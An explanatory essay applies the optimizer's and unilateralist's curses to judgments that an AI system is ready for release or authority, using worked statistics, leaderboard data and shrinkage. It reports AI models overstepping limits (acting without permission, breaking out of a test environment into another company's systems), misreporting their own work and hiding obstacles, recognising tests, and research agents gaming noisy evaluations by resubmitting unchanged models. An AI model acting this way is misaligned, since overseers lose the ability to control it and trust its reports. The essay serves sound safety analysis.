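# The optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse in judgments that AI is ready

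## What a judgment that AI is ready consists of

A readiness judgment is a decision that an AI system is safe enough to release, or to trust with authority, now instead of later. Two selection effects, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse, bias these judgments toward acting too soon, even when everyone making them is honest. OpenAI faced a modest decision of this kind in September 2026 and chose not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

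OpenAI had been aiming to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Its tests included whether the model kept to the limits a user had set and whether it reported its own work truthfully, and the model fell short on both. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools where that was unsafe, and misreported what it had and had not done. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, giving up less readily when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* carries Jain's statement and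 attributes the decision to hold back the release to the company, without naming the person or committee that made it.

An earlier test illustrates the evidence involved. Over the summer, OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Within a month, the company was holding back the next version over the same general failing, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on this one test was weak evidence of how its successor would behave.

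OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, the date of the model's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to the system card, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a system does what people intend), but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Because GPT-6 Astra was the model already on sale, this comparison doesn't show how much of the September shortfall OpenAI had repaired.

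A company can withdraw a product like GPT-6.1 Astra if it goes wrong. Here it stands for the larger decision of whether to give a far more capable system authority that nobody could later take back, either because the system could resist or because too much depended on it.

### What acting now is worth

Write V* for the true value of acting now:

V* = value of acting now − value of waiting

Waiting must be defined specifically, for example as another year of safety work followed by a fresh decision. Acting now is better than waiting if V* is above zero, and worse if V* is below zero. Because V* compares these two options, it can differ from a verdict on safety. V* can be positive for a fairly dangerous system if another year would make it no safer, and negative for a fairly safe one if a few months' work would remove most of the remaining danger.

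In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delay because people will keep dying in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them. Some writers have compared developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation on a heart patient. The patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease if it is left untreated, so he must decide whether to have the operation and when.

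His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be one third.

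But in a readiness judgment, the alternative to launching now is seldom never launching. On Bostrom's figures, if launching now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, it is worth 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life per person. An average of 40 years left corresponds, in his model, to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, so someone who waits a year has a 97.5 percent chance of living to see the launch. If the year's work cuts the risk to 15 percent, waiting is worth about 1,161 years and V* is −41. If the work cuts it only to 19 percent, waiting is worth about 1,107 years and V* is +13. The break-even point is a remaining risk of about 18 percent.

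This calculation probably overstates the harm of a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.75 percent of the world's population in a year, less than a third of the rate in the model. The real rate is lower because most people who die are old, and someone who can expect to live another 40 years is unlikely to die in the next year. At the real rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20 percent to about 19.5 percent.

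Bostrom also models cases in which the risk falls gradually as safety work proceeds, and the best wait in these models is mostly short. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best not to wait. When it is higher, the best wait is typically under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon passes, and very slow progress does too because waiting reduces the risk so little. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many cases he therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. So even an argument against long delay can imply a negative V* on the day the system is finished.

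The risk of waiting is small on any one day but accumulates, while the risk of acting comes all at once and only preparation reduces it. In a 2021 model that Bostrom summarizes, Binder treats these as "state" risk and "transition" risk, and finds that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Roughly, it is worth waiting as long as another year of work reduces risk by more than the wait adds.

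A developer that grants irrevocable authority a year too soon cannot reverse the decision, whereas one that waits a year too long loses that year but can still act the next. This asymmetry has limits, because the world may become more dangerous during the wait. Bostrom mentions specialized AI that spreads the means to make bioweapons, and tensions high enough to start a major war. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

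All these figures assume a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The main objection is that it ignores all the later generations that extinction would prevent. If humanity might otherwise last a million years, a year's delay forgoes about a millionth of what is at stake. Cutting the risk of extinction by more than that would justify the delay, provided waiting added no comparable risk of its own. Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that someone who never comes into existence has lost nothing and has no complaint. Critics answer that a policy could ruin the far future and also change who is born into it. Nobody living then could say the policy had made them worse off, yet it seems plainly wrong. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays that lower the risk of extinction can in theory be best on an impersonal view, which also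 counts possible future people. He leaves the impersonal analysis of superintelligence to later work.

V* therefore depends on whose interests count. It varies even among people alive today, since the old and the ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. Two developers who disagree about whose interests count disagree about values, and may do so without either being mistaken. The two curses instead concern developers that want the same thing but measure it imperfectly.

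### From the true value to an estimate

Nobody observes V* directly. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe passes any given test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them.

Suppose a developer has finished a system and must choose between giving it authority today and waiting a year. Suppose also that V* is −1 on some scale, so waiting is better. V* can be an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which statisticians call the expected value. For example, acting today might have a 90 percent chance of turning out 1 unit better than waiting and a 10 percent chance of turning out 19 units worse, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1. The developer should then wait even though acting today would turn out fine nine times in ten,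 so "it will probably be fine" does not establish readiness.

Suppose five teams assess the system independently. Each produces a readiness estimate, which equals V* plus an error. The estimates are −2.5, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and +0.5, so the errors are −1.5, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.5. These are random errors, which fall on both sides of the truth. Here they cancel out, so the average estimate is exactly −1. The typical size of the errors is their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error. The squared errors are 2.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1, so the standard deviation is 1. Every later worked example uses the same scale, with one unit equal to the standard deviation of the error in an estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than one unit, and a single honest estimate of this system will be above zero, on the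 wrong side, about 16 percent of the time.

Systematic error, or bias, moves every estimate the same way. Suppose the system could recognize a test and behaved better during one. All five teams' estimates might then be 1 unit higher, at −1.5, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.5. The average would be 0, and fifty more teams running the same tests would not bring it back to −1. There is some reason to worry about this in practice, because OpenAI reports in the system card that thezvi quotes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, than GPT-6 Astra had.

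Before any team reports, the developer has a prior, meaning some idea of which values are likely. For example, it might look back at ten earlier systems at the same stage. For two of them, acting at once would have been 3 units worse than waiting; for five, 1 unit worse; and for three, 1 unit better. Before testing, then, the expected value of acting now on the new system is −0.8, so the developer should be somewhat doubtful of an estimate of +0.5. A prior for irrevocable authority is harder to form because there are no earlier cases to count. In his testing model, Bostrom simply treats seven levels of initial risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely.

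The five unbiased estimates average out to the truth, but selecting among them can introduce a bias. Suppose they describe five versions of the system, each with a true value of −1, and the developer chooses the version with the highest estimate, +0.5. The developer then expects a gain from a version that would bring a loss, which is the optimizer's curse. Suppose instead that the estimates belong to five rival developers, any of which could take the same step, and each acts if its own estimate is above zero. Four of them wait, but the one that most overrates the system acts and decides the outcome for all five, which is the unilateralist's curse.

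## The optimizer's curse and why the best-looking option is overrated

Smith and Winkler (2006) coined the term "optimizer's curse" in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that if people take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, they should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The overestimate comes from using the estimates to choose. If a developer had picked an option before seeing any estimates, that option's estimate would be right on average.

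"Unbiased" here means what decision analysts call conditionally unbiased. Whatever the true values are, each option's estimate equals its true value on average, as in the example of the five teams. The postdecision surprise is the chosen option's true value minus its estimate, and the optimizer's curse means that this surprise is negative on average.

Smith and Winkler credited Brown, who observed in 1974 that the projects a firm adopts tend to look overestimated afterwards because the firm rejects those with low estimates, and Harrison and March, who analysed postdecision surprise in 1984. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls working independently on the same problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu and publishing a year after Smith and Winkler. He also notes a similar mathematical structure in the winner's curse, where the winning bidder in an auction tends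 to have misjudged the prize.

### Why the highest estimate runs high

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, give a short proof. Hold the true values fixed. Call the truly best option B, and call the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate, C. Two things follow from these definitions:

value of C ≤ value of B

estimate of C ≥ estimate of B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

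value of C − estimate of C ≤ value of B − estimate of B

The right-hand side averages zero, because B's estimate is unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is B. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less. If another option sometimes gets a higher estimate than B, the left-hand side is sometimes smaller than the right-hand side and so averages less than zero. If several options tie for best, B can be any of them.

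The proof requires only that the estimates are unbiased and that there is some chance the wrong option gets the highest estimate. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, be equally large or be independent.

### How the number of options matters

Suppose a developer is comparing several alignment methods and will either give authority to a system trained with one of them or wait. Suppose also that every method is in fact exactly as good as waiting, so V* = 0 for all of them.

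In a simplified version, each error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With two methods, the higher estimate is +1 unless both errors are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With five methods, all the errors are −1 only one time in 32, so the highest estimate averages about 0.94.

Errors that follow a bell curve can be larger than 1, so the top estimate can rise further. The table assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of one unit. Every true value is zero, so the top estimate is entirely error.

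| Methods compared | Average top estimate | Chance that at least one looks better than waiting | Chance that the top method's 95% interval contains its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 78% |
| 30 | 2.04 | almost 100% | 47% |

With five methods, the developer will almost always find one that looks better than waiting, although none is better. The average top estimate rises quickly at first as methods are added, then slowly, so a search doesn't have to be huge to mislead the developer.

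The last column is about confidence intervals, the error ranges researchers report around an estimate. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, point out that conventional intervals become unreliable for an option selected because it looked best. With thirty equally good methods, the winner's interval misses the true value more than half the time, nearly always because it lies too high. A careful report with error bars can therefore mislead if it omits how many methods the developer tried.

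### When the options really differ

Options are rarely all equal. Smith and Winkler also simulated options whose true values are evenly spaced, but a problem in their simulation model made the disappointment figures they published wrong. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures, some of which appear here. The spacing and the disappointment are both measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

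| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse weakens as the options move apart, because luck then has less effect on which one looks best. But it weakens much more slowly than the 2006 figures implied. At a spacing of 1.0, the expected disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 printed in 2006.

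At that spacing, suppose the true values are −1, 0 and +1. A developer that chooses the option with the highest estimate gets one worth about 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for picking at random. But the winning estimate averages about 1.2, so the developer should expect the chosen option to be worth about 0.5 less than its estimate.

The curse is also smaller when the estimates' errors are correlated, for example because the estimates rest on the same tests. Suppose half of each error's variance (its standard deviation squared) comes from a shared source. With five equal methods, the top estimate then averages 0.82 above the truth instead of 1.16, because the shared part moves all five estimates together and doesn't affect which comes first. The shared part can still make every method look better relative to waiting, as in the earlier case of a system that recognized its tests.

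### Optimism, regression to the mean and Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse differs from optimism, though the two are easy to confuse. An optimistic team overrates every option, even when there is only one, whereas the curse comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separate the two effects with an example in which the team overrates each option by 0.5. With a single option, the expected disappointment is 0.5, all due to optimism. With four equal options it is 1.53, of which selection adds 1.03. With ten, selection accounts for about three quarters of the total. Subtracting 0.5 from every estimate would remove the part due to optimism but leave the part due to selection.

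Removing the selection effect would still leave any shared bias in place. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about such a bias in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next system is safe. That could happen even with a single line of research and no competing methods.

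Regression to the mean is a broader pattern in which a more ordinary measurement tends to follow an extreme one. If a developer tests five equally good methods twice, the method that scored lowest in the first test will usually score higher in the second, and the one that scored highest will usually score lower. The optimizer's curse is the disappointment this causes when the developer chooses a method based on the first test. The developer adopts the highest scorer, so the lowest scorer's improvement does nothing to offset that disappointment.

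Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. It involves a change in the options themselves, as when a developer trains a model against an honesty test until the model is good at the test without being any more honest. The optimizer's curse can occur even when the options are fixed before anyone measures them.

New evidence can help distinguish these effects. If luck raised the winner's score, the score should fall when the developer repeats the same kind of test on new cases. If training toward the test raised it, the score may hold up on those cases and fall only on a different test of the same trait. Optimism would also raise the scores of options the developer chose at random.

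### Whether the curse leads to wrong choices

One objection, which Gelman raises, is that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them. Suppose the estimates for five methods are equally error-prone, and the developer had no reason beforehand to favour any method. A sensible correction would lower the top estimate but leave the order unchanged, so a developer that had to use one of the five would still choose the method with the highest estimate.

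But a developer judging readiness can also wait, and the best of five methods may still be worse than waiting. Suppose all five methods have a V* of −1. As before, a developer that assesses only one of them will wrongly prefer acting about 16 percent of the time. If it assesses all five, the highest estimate averages +0.16 and is above zero 58 percent of the time. With ten such methods, the highest estimate is above zero 82 percent of the time. Choosing among the methods does no harm because they are equally good, but acting on any of them is worse than waiting.

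So the objection is valid for ranking the options but not for deciding whether to act. The harm is greatest when the top estimate is only slightly above zero. If the best of five estimates were +4, luck in the testing would be very unlikely to explain it, because errors that large are so rare.

The ranking can also go wrong if some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose a well-tested method has a V* of +0.5 and an error with a standard deviation of half a unit. A newer, barely tested method has a V* of −0.5 and an error with a standard deviation of three units. The newer method will get the higher estimate about 37 percent of the time. If both errors had a standard deviation of one unit, this would happen about 24 percent of the time. Always taking the highest estimate therefore favours whatever the developer understands least, and a correction that allows for noise can reverse the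 order.

### Road contracts in California

Observing the curse in practice requires records of both what people expected and what they got. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö found such records for 5,610 road contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014. Each contract received an average of 5.8 sealed bids, and the department took the lowest bid 86 percent of the time. The bid serves as an estimate of the final cost, so here the winning estimate tends to be too low rather than too high.

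The winning bids added up to $24.88 billion, and the department eventually paid $27.65 billion. Some of the $2.77 billion overrun could come from systematically low bids, and some from picking the lowest bid. To separate the two, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used the 131 contracts with only one bid. No selection took place there, so any consistent gap between bid and cost had to come from systematic bias in the bids. They concluded that removing this bias would require raising bids by about 2.7 percent.

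After modelling the remaining contracts, they attributed about 24 percent of the overrun to systematic error and 67 percent to selection, with 9 percent unexplained. Their 95 percent intervals are wide, from 0 to 45 percent for the systematic share and from 49 to 82 percent for selection.

The split also depends on lone bidders making the same kind of error as competing ones. A contractor who expects rivals has more reason to bid low and recover the money later through changes to the contract. If competing contractors did this more often, the share attributed to selection would include some of the effect of this strategy. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also treat the errors in different bids as independent. Their result is good evidence that selection can matter a great deal in real decisions, but the exact share is much less certain.

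In one of their simulations, systematic error caused 44 percent of the disappointment. An analyst who compared estimates with results only for the chosen options would have blamed systematic error for all of it. A developer that kept readiness estimates only for the systems it released could make the same mistake. It would conclude that its evaluators were too optimistic, when much of the problem came from how it chose among their estimates.

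### Private variants on a leaderboard

AI developers often choose among many versions of a model before release. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that developers could test several variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The paper's later conference version, which doesn't name the company, reports that one provider tested 27 variants and then made public a model that ranked second.

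Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they ran an experiment with those models. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, but such noise is the source of the optimizer's curse. Ranges of about 20 points either way imply a standard deviation of roughly 10. Publishing the higher-scoring of two identical copies would therefore overstate its score by about 6 points on average. If 27 variants were equally good and each was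 scored with this much noise, publishing the highest-scoring one would overstate its score by about 20.

The two sides also disagreed about a simulation of private testing. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends almost entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds the more important criticism that the simulation combines real differences in quality between variants with luck. Helping a developer find better variants is part of what a test is for, so only the part of the winning score that comes from luck is error.

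LMArena estimated that luck added about 11 points to a score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected this to fade as new visitors voted on the published model. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. On this evidence, the curse affects the leaderboard, but once a model has many votes, the effect is much smaller than the largest simulated figure. Safety tests can be more vulnerable, because rare failures leave only a few cases to count.

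### Automated alignment researchers

Automation makes it easy to try many methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train bad behaviour out of smaller models. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

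The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, and the winner for each failure was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning score is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors, the top estimate would average about 2.6 units above the truth. The real bias is probably smaller, since the methods differed in quality and many built on each other. A chart of the best score so far can't show how much was luck, because a running maximum never falls and would rise even if the methods weren't improving. Later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, which is better evidence of real improvement because luck alone wouldn't produce that trend.

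Chen and colleagues retested the winning methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods for two further checks, so it became part of the selection. One check applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The other used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the response. Nobody had used the Petri results to choose these methods, so the optimizer's curse did not inflate those results. The chosen methods did better than no treatment in almost every comparison, and the improvement carried over to the larger models.

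This is strong evidence that the winning methods do some good. It doesn't show how far the original scores were inflated, because the retests used different benchmarks and scales from the first round. A smaller gain on a new benchmark could reflect luck, Goodhart's law or a harder test. In a separate experiment, agents that worked to improve only one benchmark found methods whose gains didn't generalize, which is some sign of Goodhart's law.

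Selection also complicates the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each comparison set the best of about 150 methods against the best of about four human ideas, and the people couldn't revise theirs after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest.

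Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its failure, though none of the cheating attempts became a reported winner. A developer that retests an unchanged system until it passes benefits from noise in the same way, since a system that fails four tests in five has an 89 percent chance of passing at least one test in ten.

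The experiment closest to a real readiness judgment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data on it over about 60 hours. The best result scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This time, Claude Sonnet 5 used the Petri score to guide its search, so the 65 percent is the highest of more than 50 noisy results. Unless Anthropic also picked the released version by its score on this audit, the true gap is probably wider than seven points.

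## Shrinking an estimate toward prior expectations

Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with what the developer expected before testing, and only then choosing. This method, called shrinkage, moves every estimate toward the prior expectation, and moves noisier estimates further. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), called the solution "rather straightforward". The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a prior, which is hard to find for a system unlike any before it.

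### The correction for bell-shaped errors

Suppose the developer's prior for V* is a bell curve, and the errors in its tests follow one too. An estimate can then differ from the prior mean for two reasons. The method may really be better or worse than the developer expected, and the test may be wrong:

estimate − prior mean = (V* − prior mean) + error

The developer sees only the total and wants to know how much of it is real. If the two parts are independent, their variances add up, and the real part's share of the total variance is

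w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

This share is also the right fraction of the difference to believe. If the developer believes a fraction w, the part of the real difference it fails to capture is

(V* − prior mean) − w × (estimate − prior mean) = (1 − w) × (V* − prior mean) − w × error

The covariance of this remainder with the total difference is (1 − w) × prior variance − w × error variance, which is zero when w has the value above. With bell curves, zero covariance here means that the two are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the estimate turns out to be, and the best guess at V* is

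corrected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

When the test is very precise, w is close to 1 and shrinking barely changes the estimate. As the test gets noisier, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward what the developer believed before the test.

Suppose a developer expects alignment methods to be, on average, 1 unit worse than waiting, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Method A is barely tested and is estimated to be 2.0 units better than waiting, with an error of 2 units. Method B is well tested and is estimated to be 1.2 units better, with an error of half a unit.

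A: w = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected value is −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4

B: w = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the corrected value is −1 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 0.76

A has the higher raw estimate, but after shrinkage it ranks below both B and waiting. On these assumptions, A has about a one in three chance of being better than waiting, and B has about a 96 percent chance.

The verdict on A depends on the prior. The table keeps the prior standard deviation at 1 and changes only the prior mean.

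| Prior mean | Corrected value of A | Corrected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| −1 | −0.40 | 0.76 |
| −2 | −1.20 | 0.56 |
| −5 | −3.60 | −0.04 |

Two developers with identical test results could disagree about A just because one expects methods to be half a unit better than the other does. But they would agree about B unless one was extremely pessimistic.

Shrinkage also amounts to raising the action threshold, the level an estimate must exceed before the developer acts. Setting the corrected value to zero and solving for the estimate gives

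action threshold = −prior mean × error variance / prior variance

With a prior mean of −1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0.25 for B and 4 for A. A's estimate of 2.0 was only half its threshold.

### Why the number of options drops out

If the prior is right, a developer that tried thirty methods doesn't need to shrink the winner's estimate more than one that tried five. The next table assumes that true values vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that each estimate has an error of 1 unit, so w is one half.

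| Methods compared | Average top estimate | Average corrected value of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.64 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 1.89 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The top estimate overstates the truth more as the number of methods grows. But it also moves further from the prior mean, so the same formula shrinks it more.

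The general reason, according to Andrews and colleagues, is that the estimates determine which option wins, so someone who has already taken all of them into account learns nothing more from knowing the winner. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that the average surprise is zero because, for any set of estimates, every option, including the winner, has a corrected value equal to its average true value given those estimates. The post adds that choosing by corrected values leads to decisions at least as good on average, because it picks the option with the highest average true value given the evidence.

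Choosing the option with the highest corrected value does not bring back the optimizer's curse. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that it should, since the corrected values are themselves new estimates. But a corrected value is right on average given the estimates the developer has, so choosing on the basis of those estimates doesn't bias it. Choosing this way does bias the raw estimates, because they are right on average only for a given true value, and the developer doesn't know that value when it chooses.

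An outsider with a sound prior could therefore correct a winner's estimate without knowing how many rival methods the developer had tried. But if the developer tests one unchanged system ten times and reports only the best score, that score doesn't have the error of a single test, so the formula will shrink it too little. The outsider then needs the average of all ten scores.

All of this depends on the prior being right. Suppose all five methods really have a V* of −1, but the developer assumes that true values vary with a standard deviation of 1. The top estimate averages +0.16, and shrinkage brings it down to −0.42, which is still more than half a unit too high. Even so, the overly wide prior helps a good deal in this case, because it cuts the chance that at least one method looks better than waiting from 58 percent to 11 percent.

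A related puzzle, raised in the post on crossvalidation, is that with an extremely wide prior, w is almost 1 and shrinkage does almost nothing, yet the proof still implies zero average surprise. That result holds only if the true values really are that widely spread, in which case the best option is usually so far ahead that luck seldom changes which one is chosen. A developer that chooses a very wide prior because it knows little gets almost no correction and has no such lead to protect it. Shrinkage alone also doesn't remove the bias that arises when any of several developers can act.

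### Where a prior could come from

One source for the prior is the record of earlier methods. In the earlier example of ten past systems, acting at once was worth −0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A new estimate of +0.5 with an error of 1 unit then shrinks to about +0.06. That calculation assumes the values follow a bell curve. If the only possible values are the three that occurred, −3, −1 and +1, the corrected value is about +0.24, so the shape of the prior matters when the result is this close to zero.

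A record like this has other weaknesses. The developer has to decide whether the comparable cases are all past alignment methods, only recent ones, or only those used on its most capable systems. It also learns most about the systems it released, which it chose because they looked good, so the record will probably make the typical method seem better than it is.

A developer can also estimate the prior from the spread among the candidates, an approach known as empirical Bayes. If the errors are independent, the variance of the estimates is roughly the prior variance plus the error variance, so a developer that knows how noisy its tests are can subtract the error variance to estimate the prior variance.

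Suppose the five estimates from earlier, −2.5, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and +0.5, belong to five different methods. Their average is −1 and their sample variance is 1.25. Subtracting an error variance of 1 leaves a prior variance of 0.25, so w is 0.2 and the top estimate shrinks from +0.5 to −0.7. Every true value in that example was −1, so the correction reduces the top estimate's error from 1.5 to 0.3.

But five estimates are far too few to measure the spread reliably. A 95 percent interval for the prior variance runs from zero to about 9, so the corrected top estimate could be anywhere from −1 to about +0.35. With around 150 candidates, as in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, the developer could measure the spread much better, although methods that build on one another provide less information than independent ones.

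Hierarchical models combine the two sources by treating the prior's mean or spread as uncertain and updating it with the data. In the version Smith and Winkler suggested, estimates shrink toward a weighted average of the developer's initial expectation and the candidates' mean. In his July 2026 post, *The optimizer’s curse*, Gelman notes that his 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, for different problems. Smith and Winkler consider a choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while Gelman considers a series of choices between two options, where adding up the better-looking estimates overstates the series' total value.

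These methods work best for organizations that make the same kind of decision many times. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) presents a hierarchical method for large numbers of experiments and evaluates it at Meta. In a 2025 version of the paper, the model has one overall measure of spread and a separate factor for each experiment, so some estimates can shrink more than others. Mudd and colleagues report less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, even when some of the model's assumptions were badly wrong. No developer has a set of past decisions about giving AI irrevocable authority that is comparable to the many experiments Meta can draw on.

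Shrinkage can also fail when data is plentiful. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on estimates of how well children from different American neighbourhoods do as adults. Empirical Bayes with a bell-shaped prior reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it. The intervals around the chosen neighbourhoods contained the true value from 1 percent to just over 80 percent of the time, depending on the region. They did worse on average where the bell-shaped prior fit less well.

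### The dispute over made-up priors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for shrinkage in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized people who choose charities by multiplying rough guesses together and trusting the result. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, but a ranking by average score puts the first restaurant on top.

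The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. That rule gives the first restaurant about 3.97 stars and the second about 4.70. This is the same kind of shrinkage, and the number of reviews determines w. Karnofsky acknowledged that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and he believed its rankings had changed dramatically when it changed the number.

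For charities he used the bell-curve formula, which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out for the post. The formula implies that, beyond a certain point, a bigger claim should impress people less if its error grows in proportion. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error also as large as X, the corrected value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

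In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with shrinkage but objected that the right prior in such cases isn't a bell curve. A bell curve gives almost no probability to values far from the mean. If the prior instead treats very large values as rare but possible, an extreme estimate shrinks much less. This matters for superintelligence, where the supposed gains and losses lie far outside past experience. Shrinking an estimate of enormous benefit doesn't refute it if the bell curve had all but ruled out that benefit from the start.

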